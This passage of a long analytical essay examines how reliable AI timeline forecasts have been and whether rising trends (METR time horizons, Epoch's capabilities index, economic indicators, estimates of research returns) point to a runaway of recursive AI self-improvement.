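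If people in every decade predict that AI will arrive in twenty years, most of them must be wrong, whenever it arrives, because only those who make the prediction about twenty years beforehand can be right. This pattern therefore suggests that the predicted dates contain little information, but it doesn't suggest that AI is far away.

One of the paper's main findings was mistaken. Armstrong and Sotala had reported that 62 experts and 33 non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, with 21 of the experts and 13 of the others in the popular range. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* later pointed out that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and that several people, including Good and Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong sorted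 the forecasters correctly, 54 per cent of the predictions by researchers working on human-level AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. He called the data incredibly sparse, but predictions do seem to differ by type of forecaster.

The paper also tested a suspicion close to Shermer's, that prophets include their own generation in the future they predict. Kevin Kelly had proposed a "Maes-Garreau law", which says that people expect a wonderful technology to arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of those dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

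That test checks only whether the predicted date falls near the end of the forecaster's life, whereas Shermer complained about any date within it. *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong's blog post on the same data, includes a more direct count by Sotala. Assuming that everyone lives to 80, he found that 31 of 65 predictions placed AI within the forecaster's lifetime, or 19 of 46 when he counted only each person's earliest prediction. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the data, shows almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and how long they expect to wait (r = −0.017). If people fitted the date to their own lives, older forecasters should expect AI sooner.

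So the suspicion fits forecasts of human-level AI poorly. It may fit the forecasts Shermer had in mind better, since human-level AI would not in itself save anybody from dying. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Pattie Maes of MIT once collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers. The dates reportedly matched the forecasters' seventieth birthdays, but nobody kept the data.

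### Asking people who had not volunteered

Surveys include the views of people who would not have made a public prediction. In 1973 Donald Michie published a survey that asked computer scientists when machines would show intelligence at adult human level. MIRI reports that the most common answer was "More than 50 years", which means after 2023. That answer has held up much better than Minsky's prediction three years earlier, although it was also much easier to get right because it had no end date. AI Impacts compared later surveys with public statements by similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade further off. The well-known record of failed forecasts therefore partly reflects who chooses to make predictions in public.

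Surveys have their own problems, the worst being that answers depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, the combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2059 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. A reader's comment on that article adds that in 2023 the researchers' date for full automation of labour was 69 years later. The two questions sound nearly the same, and a forecaster with a firm idea of the future would not answer them so differently.

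People can forecast AI fairly well over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 volunteers, half of whom expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. They were also almost exactly right about a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified (a forecast of 88 per cent, against an actual score of 80.9) and underestimated it on a set of cybersecurity tasks (62 per cent, against 82). They forecast that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

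Those who expected such AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. The two groups therefore differ mostly in what they think the test scores mean, and a year of accurate forecasts doesn't show which group has the right date.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it reported that recent test results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to distrust the panel's later dates, but it doesn't show how much earlier they should be, because AI can do better than expected on tests and still take a long time to replace a professional.

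### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The Institute surveyed the same panel in April and May, along with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It gave their dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The figures for Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, come from its question list of 26 July.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median or likely date |
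|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes set tests of conversation, reasoning, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
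| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats a professional better than 90 per cent of their peers, in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Different definitions explain some of the gap. A system could automate AI research but be unable to assemble a model car, or pass every test on Metaculus but perform worse than a good barrister. The Institute's dates also apply only if human-level AI arrives this century, to which the experts gave a median chance of 80 per cent. The chance they give it of arriving by 2050 is therefore roughly half of that, or 40 per cent, so their overall median must be later than 2050. But definitions can't fully explain a gap of more than twenty years between people who have seen the same systems.

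The forecast with the earliest dates is also the least settled. In January 2026 HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following *The Guardian*, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast for fully automated coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, and for superintelligence to 2034. Kokotajlo's median estimate for automated coding was late 2029. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028.

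On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They were responding to an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, made by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They calculated that, if METR's estimate is right, the speed-up is five months ahead of the original scenario. METR gave a wide range for its estimate. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusions.

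The group had said it would revise its dates in both directions, as forecasters should when they learn something. But the dates moved several years later and back again within twenty months, so each is much less certain than it looks. The Metaculus forecast has moved less. Its median for the first general AI system was 2031 in June 2024 and is 2032 now, so the event is only slightly closer after two years of rapid progress.

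People who expect AI to change the world soon also disagree with each other. Anthropic has said it expects AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the chance of this at around 6 per cent.

### Uncertainty in both directions

Armstrong and Sotala expected a bad record before they counted any forecasts. Research on expertise shows that people judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right, as in weather forecasting. The arrival of human-level AI is a one-time event, and most people who predict it never learn whether they were right. Predicting it is also harder if AI needs new ideas rather than just more work of a familiar kind, which people can schedule fairly well. Mathematicians, for example, seldom say when somebody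 will solve a famous problem.

This record does not favour a late date. A sceptic who argues that AI must be centuries away because everyone who expected it soon has been wrong is also predicting a timeline, with no more feedback than the others had. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the record gives strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" of any date.

More uncertainty makes both early and late dates more likely. Suppose someone's forecast for human-level AI is a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of five years. The chance of it arriving before 2035 is then only about 0.1 per cent. If they widen the standard deviation to fifteen years because past forecasts were poor, that chance rises to 16 per cent, and so does the chance of it arriving after 2065.

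## Whether rising trends point to a runaway

Forecasts of an early runaway often start from a steeply rising graph, such as one of computing power per dollar, the dates of great inventions or the test scores of AI models. How far such a graph supports a runaway depends on what kind of curve the trend is following, and it is often impossible to tell from the early part.

### Three kinds of growth

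Let A be the growing quantity, such as the speed of computers, and A₀ its level at the start. In exponential growth, A grows in proportion to its size:

dA/dt = kA, so A = A₀e^(kt)

Here t is time and k is the growth rate. The doubling time is always 0.69/k, or about seven years at 10 per cent a year.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises as A rises:

dA/dt = kA^(1+ε), with ε above zero

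Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite at t = 1/(εkA₀^ε).

An S-curve has a ceiling, M, that slows the growth as A approaches it:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M)

While A is small compared with M, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is almost exponential.

All three curves in the table start at 1 and initially grow by about 10 per cent a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbolic curve has an ε of 0.2, so it reaches infinity in year 50.

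| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 30 | 16.9 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 40 | 35.5 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 148.4 | infinite |

In year 10 the highest curve is only about 14 per cent above the lowest, so someone whose measurements might be 15 per cent out could not tell the curves apart. By year 30 the hyperbolic curve is far ahead, but the S-curve is still within a fifth of the exponential, so an approaching ceiling is harder to detect than hyperbolic growth.

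Only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense given in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, which is a growth rate that goes to infinity. Real quantities never reach infinity, so the date at which a hyperbolic formula does is only the date by which it must have failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbolic curve to the history of world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. They were partly joking, but the fit was good, because larger populations had grown faster. The growth rate then peaked in the 1960s and has more than halved since.

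### S-curves and milestones

The most common objection to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is that exponential growth always turns out to be the first half of an S-curve. The science writer Adam Becker makes this objection in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who wrongly predicted a low ceiling for internet use, has made it at the greatest length. His *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) compares technologies to rabbits in a fenced field, which multiply quickly until they start to run out of grass.

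Modis also tried to estimate how much growth is left. By his reckoning, an S-curve has visibly diverged from an exponential once it reaches about 13 per cent of its ceiling, which leaves room for a further sevenfold increase. He also argued that a process less than a tenth complete cannot seriously affect society, comparing it to a seedling that a rabbit can still eat. From these rules and three historical examples, he concluded that any trend already changing society has at most about fourteenfold growth ahead of it.

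One of his own examples contradicts this. Intel's 386 processor, used in many office computers in the late 1980s, had 275,000 transistors. The Intel chip he expected in 2012 had 3.1 billion, over 11,000 times as many. He also expected transistor counts to grow by less than another factor of eight before Moore's law, their regular doubling, ended. Nvidia's largest chip had about 7 billion transistors in 2012, and each of the two pieces of silicon in its 2024 Blackwell processor has 104 billion, nearly fifteen times as many.

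Kurzweil replies that a new technology takes over before the old one levels off. American oil, another of Modis's examples, shows how this can happen. In 2012 an S-curve fitted the history of production well, but hydraulic fracturing then opened up new deposits, and by 2018 annual output had passed its 1970 peak. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He is surely right, and Kurzweil agrees but expects the levelling off to come only after the singularity, so they disagree about where the ceiling is.

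Fitting a curve to early data is a poor way to tell whether a rising trend will level off. When Modis fitted an S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, it levelled off below 10 billion. When he fitted one to the past two thousand years, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion people, give or take 75 per cent. An S-curve will also nearly always fit better than an exponential, because an exponential is the special case of an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling. Modis found that an S-curve fitted American GDP three times as well as an exponential, and he predicted that growth would slow progressively from 2013. Growth has averaged a little over 2 per cent a year since then, no slower than in the dozen years before.

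Kurzweil's critics have stronger evidence in counts of inventions. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, took over 7,000 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided them by world population. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he reported that the rate per person had peaked in 1873. Overall progress may not have slowed, because population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so the yearly total could have held steady while the rate per person fell by over three-quarters. But if progress had doubled every decade, as Kurzweil estimated, the yearly total would have risen about 9,000-fold, far too much for population growth to offset. Kurzweil's defenders would have to argue that recent innovations are much more important than old ones.

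Kurzweil's evidence includes a chart on which the gaps between major events, from the origin of life to the computer, shrink steadily towards the present. Critics object that he chose the events. People remember recent history in more detail than ancient history, so the milestones on a list from 1900 would probably have clustered around railways and the telegraph, and pointed to a singularity soon afterwards.

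Kurzweil answers the suspicion that he picked events to suit himself by pointing out that other people's lists show the same pattern. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* reproduces a chart from Kurzweil's website of milestones that Modis had compiled from twelve sources and a list of his own. This rules out that suspicion, but the lists could still share a bias towards recent times. Modis also fitted an S-curve to the same milestones, on which the rate of change peaked around 1990.

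Twenty years later, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis compared the two curves with events since. The exponential implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. His S-curve put the next one around 2033. This is a fair test, but it depends on a judgement about what counts as a milestone. A defender of the exponential could count the smartphone as the 2008 milestone and the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design on which today's language models are based, as the 2018 one.

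### Nordhaus's tests

Economic statistics leave less room for this kind of choice. Kurzweil was reluctant to turn his ideas into forecasts of economic growth in *The Singularity is Near*, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, but accelerating technology should eventually make incomes grow faster. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus worked out what else one should expect to see, set out six tests, and applied them to the United States.

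His theory depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs to production, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to labour. If firms respond by using over 10 per cent more of it relative to labour, the elasticity is above 1, and computing takes a growing share of spending. If they use only 5 per cent more, the elasticity is below 1 and the share shrinks. Inputs that improve more slowly then hold back the economy, however cheap computing gets.

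Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and information technology that improves by 10 per cent a year. Machines gradually take over production, including the production of more machines, and after about 70 years the growth rate goes off the chart. Wages also soar, though workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the economy accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model therefore describes machines replacing workers in general, and would miss a runaway that began with machines speeding up research.

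The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now repeats three of the six tests every month and adds other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | Nordhaus's result | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Dropped, because estimates are hard to keep up to date |
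| Productivity growth rises | Failed: it peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed, but slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Failed | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | Passed, but slowly | Mild evidence on two measures, strong on a third |
| Productivity speeds up outside the technology industries, where official figures may have missed better computers | Failed | Dropped, because regular data are lacking |

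Nordhaus extended the trends in the two tests that passed to estimate when they would reach the levels at which growth takes off in his model. He defined the singularity as economic growth above 20 per cent a year. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 and would reach the critical 80 per cent around 2100. Information technology would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. He concluded that the singularity "is not near".

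Nordhaus tested the claim of a runaway as a sceptic should. He derived the signs from a model of the event, said which results would count for or against it, reported the two that supported it, and made measurements that others could repeat. By July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated six of its twelve indicators neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, but it saw "no decisive evidence" of one. Output and productivity were still growing at their usual rates.

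The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they sound. The Lab compares each indicator with its level around 2010. It gives the top rating if the latest figure is higher than about 95 per cent of the values that chance variation around that level would produce. An indicator can therefore get the top rating by continuing to rise at its old pace. Capital's share of income has done this, so it shows a persistent trend but no acceleration.

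Nordhaus's failed tests are also less damaging to the case for a singularity than they look. One concerned the ratio of capital to output, which the Lab argues would probably fall eventually, because each machine would produce more and more. He also got his dates by extending slow trends in a straight line, although the theory he was testing predicts that they will bend. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant said that such economic arguments alone would probably lead them to put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below a half, but would still leave a meaningful chance of one soon. That seems about right, because national accounts are good evidence only that no economic takeoff is under way.

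### METR's time horizons

Measurements of AI itself should show an acceleration sooner. The best known are published in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR times human experts on over a hundred software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model then attempts each task about eight times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

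GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of three and a half minutes. GPT-5 reached 3 hours 34 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimated time horizon of 16 hours or more.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, which multiplies it by 3.3 in a year. In January 2026 it calculated a doubling time of 131 days from models released since 2023, and 89 days from those released since 2024. A correction in March cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates of the doubling time by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are around four months, which multiplies the horizon by eight in a year.

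In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, so this is the sort of evidence that believers in a runaway need. But the doubling time has clearly shortened only once so far, which could also mean that growth has switched from one exponential to a steeper one. Further shortening would help tell the two apart, but METR's current tasks can no longer show it, because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The set has too few very long tasks, so a model that succeeds at nearly all of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200.

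Even a clear rise in time horizons towards infinity would be hard to interpret. Skilled people can work on a project for months by checking their results and correcting their mistakes. If an AI system learned to do this as reliably, its success rate might never fall below half, however long the task, and its time horizon would be infinite. It would then match a person at software work, which is a long way from superintelligence. Time horizons could therefore follow a hyperbolic curve without any runaway in intelligence.

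### Epoch's capabilities index

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no fixed upper limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 by definition and GPT-5 scores 150. On an index of this type, each additional point multiplies a model's odds of solving any given problem by a constant factor. A straight line on the index can therefore represent exponential growth on another scale. Time horizons, for example, have grown roughly exponentially while the index has risen in straight lines.

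Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that, though it warns that the figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also calculates that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Companies train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successful attempts.

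Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight types of curve, including exponential and hyperbolic ones, on four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well the curve predicted the following six months, then repeated the test with later dates. For three measures (the index, the logarithm of METR's horizons and a combined mathematics score), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on an exact growth rate.

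The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions companies have not trained them for, or because there were few early results to compare with. Still, the three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may have sped up much less in work that is harder to check.

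Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the index had risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September. On trend, the best score would have been about 166 by then, so Astra was roughly a point ahead. The margin of error for Claude Fable 5's score was three points either way.

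The index therefore gives little support to Amodei's claim that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, but it doesn't refute the claim either. If the pace had risen by half in June, to 21 points a year, the best score would have been less than two points above the old trend by September, too small a difference to detect. The index also leaves out models that people outside the companies cannot yet test.

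One abrupt change of pace followed by two steady years looks more like Kurzweil's chain of S-curves than like hyperbolic growth. In a runaway, the pace would have kept rising, from 8 points a year to 15 and then to 25 or 40.

### Growth that money can buy

These trends show that AI is improving fast, but a runaway also requires AI's own work to speed up that improvement.

Suppose a company triples its computing power every year, and its models double in ability with each tripling. Their ability grows exponentially, doubling every year, although AI has contributed nothing to the research. If investors then pay for a ninefold increase in computing power every year, ability doubles every six months. Growth speeds up as it would at the start of a runaway, but it stops when the company stops adding computing power.

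Part of the acceleration of 2024 may have been temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the cost of training a model, so companies could increase their spending on it much faster than their total budgets. Once it makes up a large part of the budget, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the budget does.

A better place to look for feedback is the part of progress that doesn't come from more computing. Epoch AI has used its index to isolate this part, and estimates that training a model of a given ability takes about a sixth as much computing each year as it did the year before. These savings come from better software, which researchers produce, whether they are people or machines. A constant factor of six every year is exponential growth. In the early stages of a runaway, the factor itself would rise, which would look more like six one year, ten the next and thirty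 the year after, while research staff and computing grew no faster than before.

Money can also create a feedback loop, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Railways and electricity companies grew similarly, by investing their profits in expansion. But this loop can't go faster than customers sign contracts and factories produce chips, and people do most of the work in both. It could keep AI on a steep exponential for years without shortening the doubling time.

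A steady trend doesn't prove that AI contributes nothing to its own progress. Improvements may be getting harder to find, and growing help from AI may be the only thing keeping the trend steady. Or people may still be doing nearly all the important research, with ever larger budgets. The index would rise by 14 points a year in either case.

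## Whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down

If AI did all the research that goes into better AI, each improvement would increase the supply of research, because better software means more artificial researchers or more capable ones. It would also use up an easy discovery and leave harder ones. A runaway happens only if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of making discoveries. Sceptics have mostly stressed the rising difficulty, while believers have focused on the growing supply. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include both in one calculation and estimate that the supply is still growing too slowly for a runaway, though the gap seems to be closing.

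### A large claim about growth

The most systematic case for expecting a slowdown is *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he rejects the claim that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate. He gives five reasons: the claim is extraordinary, good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks hold up the whole process, physical limits rule out some routes to improvement, and intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power.

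To show how much growth believers expect, Thorstad cites a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which a machine's intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen months, and then goes to infinity. A quantity that doubles every two years, as transistor counts did under Moore's law, takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Many things grow very fast for a while, so believers in Bostrom's version need a reason to think that intelligence would keep doing so through many doublings.

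This argument is weaker against smaller claims. Chan and colleagues estimate a tenfold speed-up, which would still be a runaway by their definition but doesn't require a mind a thousand times more intelligent than ours.

### Fishing in a deep pond

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch because they live near the surface and take any bait. The remaining fish live deeper and are warier, so each catch takes longer.

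Drug research is one of his examples. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, and in the 2000s they approved less than one. Tighter safety rules probably explain part of the fall. In agriculture, rich countries raised their research spending by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 per cent.

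The figures for computer chips matter most here. Thorstad cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, halving about every ten years. Moore's law held over that period only because the industry put in eighteen times as much research.

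Thorstad thinks artificial researchers would have one advantage, because part of what makes research hard for people is how much they must learn before they can add anything. But he argues that the easier discoveries run out no matter who does the research, because that difficulty comes from the problem itself.

Walsh had made a similar argument in 2016. Like Chalmers, he noted that a system whose gains keep halving could improve itself for ever and still not get far. He also quoted Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who called the problem a "complexity brake". Allen thought that the deeper scientists go into a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge they need for each step.

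Ramez Naam also used the drug figures in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the futurist George Dvorsky. People in the drug industry call the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. Naam added a mathematical argument about a large class of problems called NP-hard, such as finding the shortest route through many cities. Every known exact method for solving them takes exponentially longer as the problem grows. If each extra city doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities in the same time.

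Naam's mathematics is right, but it may not apply to AI research. People rarely need an exact solution to a hard problem, and finding a good approximate one often takes little computation. Walsh, who made the same argument as Naam, conceded that much of AI consists of such shortcuts, but noted that they too have limits.

In the same debate, Naam observed that corporations are already superhuman intelligences working for their own growth, and that none has had runaway growth in intelligence. This is a good reply to the claim that any intelligent organisation that seeks to grow must do so. However, a company can add researchers only by hiring people, who take more than twenty years to raise and educate. A company with artificial researchers could add more by copying files, as long as it had enough computers to run them.

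### The simplest model of the loop

These examples show that the same amount of research produces less progress as a field matures. Whether self-improvement would slow down depends on how that decline compares with the growth in the amount of research.

The simplest model has two quantities. A is the quality of AI software, and C is all the research anyone has ever done on it. They are related by the returns to research, r:

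A = C^r

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as good does twice as much research per day. Then C grows at a rate equal to A, in suitable units:

dC/dt = A

For A to double, C must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of quality therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the workforce is twice as productive after each doubling, so the time needed changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1).

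The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes twelve months.

| Doubling of software quality | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 16 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 5th | 39 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10th | 174 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| All ten together | 53½ years | 10 years | 5 years 5 months |

At r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much research as the last. The workforce doubles each time, so each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer, and the tenth alone takes over 14 years. At r = 1, the research needed and the workforce both double, so the pace stays the same. At r = 1.3, each doubling needs 1.7 times as much research as the last, but the workforce doubles, so each takes about 15 per cent less time. The formula would then fit infinitely many doublings into about 81 months, so it must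 fail before then.

Ideas get harder to find in every column of the table, including the column that shows a runaway. Thorstad warns that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles. He is right, but the workforce also compounds over those cycles. His evidence from drugs, farming and chips therefore can't settle whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down until someone works out r.

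If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. (These are yearly efforts, but when growth is steady the cumulative total rises at the same rate.) The returns to research were therefore about 5, meaning that each doubling of effort brought about five doublings in transistor count, even though chips are a classic case of declining research productivity. No runaway followed, because people did most of the research, and their numbers did not double every time the chips improved.

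Thorstad is more successful against Bostrom's model. Bostrom assumed that a machine's research effort would rise in proportion to its intelligence, and that progress would get easier as intelligence rose. He based the second assumption on Moore's law, supposing that computers had doubled in capacity about every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. But Bloom and colleagues found that the effort rose eighteen-fold. In the model above, Bostrom's assumption amounts to an infinite r, where every doubling takes the same amount of research as the last. Yudkowsky's 1996 series of halving intervals depends on the same assumption. A runaway needs only an r above 1, however, so Bostrom assumed far more than he needed to.

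Thorstad also objects to the evidence for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the assumption that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers had mentioned Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but whose work, unlike the average person's, led to the computer. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when good ideas were easier to find.

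The same objection applies to any measured value of r, because even if r is 1.3 today, it will not stay there for ever. If r fell below 1 after two doublings in AI software performance, the speed-up would hardly be noticeable, but if it fell after ten, the software would already be about a thousand times better.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. They usually measure quality by how much less computing power a program needs to reach the same result as before.

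In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli of the AI policy institute GovAI collected the published estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. They include figures from Ege Erdil and colleagues, who studied computer chess, and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who wrote for Epoch AI. Two more come from Forethought, one from Eth and Davidson's paper and one from its follow-up, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

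| Source | Type of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson, Forethought | Several kinds | None | 1–4 |

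Eth and Davidson concluded from their evidence that feedback "could overcome" diminishing returns, and most of the central estimates in the table are also above 1. But most of the ranges include values on both sides of 1, and in the model, progress speeds up above 1 and slows down below it. Only the range for language models, the most relevant type of software, is entirely above 1, and its lower end is barely above it.

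The agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Houlden say that both Forethought papers draw heavily on the same earlier estimates, so the papers are not independent. Most AI companies don't publish how much research they do, so outsiders often estimate it from the number of employees, which includes sales and administrative staff.

A more serious problem is that researchers' computing power grew throughout the period. If they found better methods partly because they could run bigger experiments, an estimate based on staff numbers wrongly attributes some of the progress from extra computing power to the researchers. The true r for adding researchers without adding chips would then be lower than the estimate.

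Tadepalli thinks a single number leaves out something important. In the simple model, enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

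A runaway could stop if AI gets cheaper to run but can't learn new tasks, because the number of artificial researchers would grow while the work that only people can do held back progress. It could also stop if AI learns every task but gets no cheaper to run, because a fixed number of artificial researchers would have to cover more and more work.

To measure capability, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. On this estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still required people. That is more than three times as fast as a runaway requires. Efficiency was the more likely obstacle, because its returns were 1.07, barely above the threshold for a runaway.

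Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain figure at random from its plausible range. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of a runaway, because it depends on the ranges chosen and on the model being right. The more useful result is that runaways depended heavily on the growth in efficiency, which is poorly known. They occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

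METR's results may also overstate how quickly AI can take over research. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear answers, and they leave out the parts of research that people find hardest to describe, such as choosing a promising question. If those parts take up more of the work than METR's task lengths suggest, AI will take over the remaining work more slowly.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

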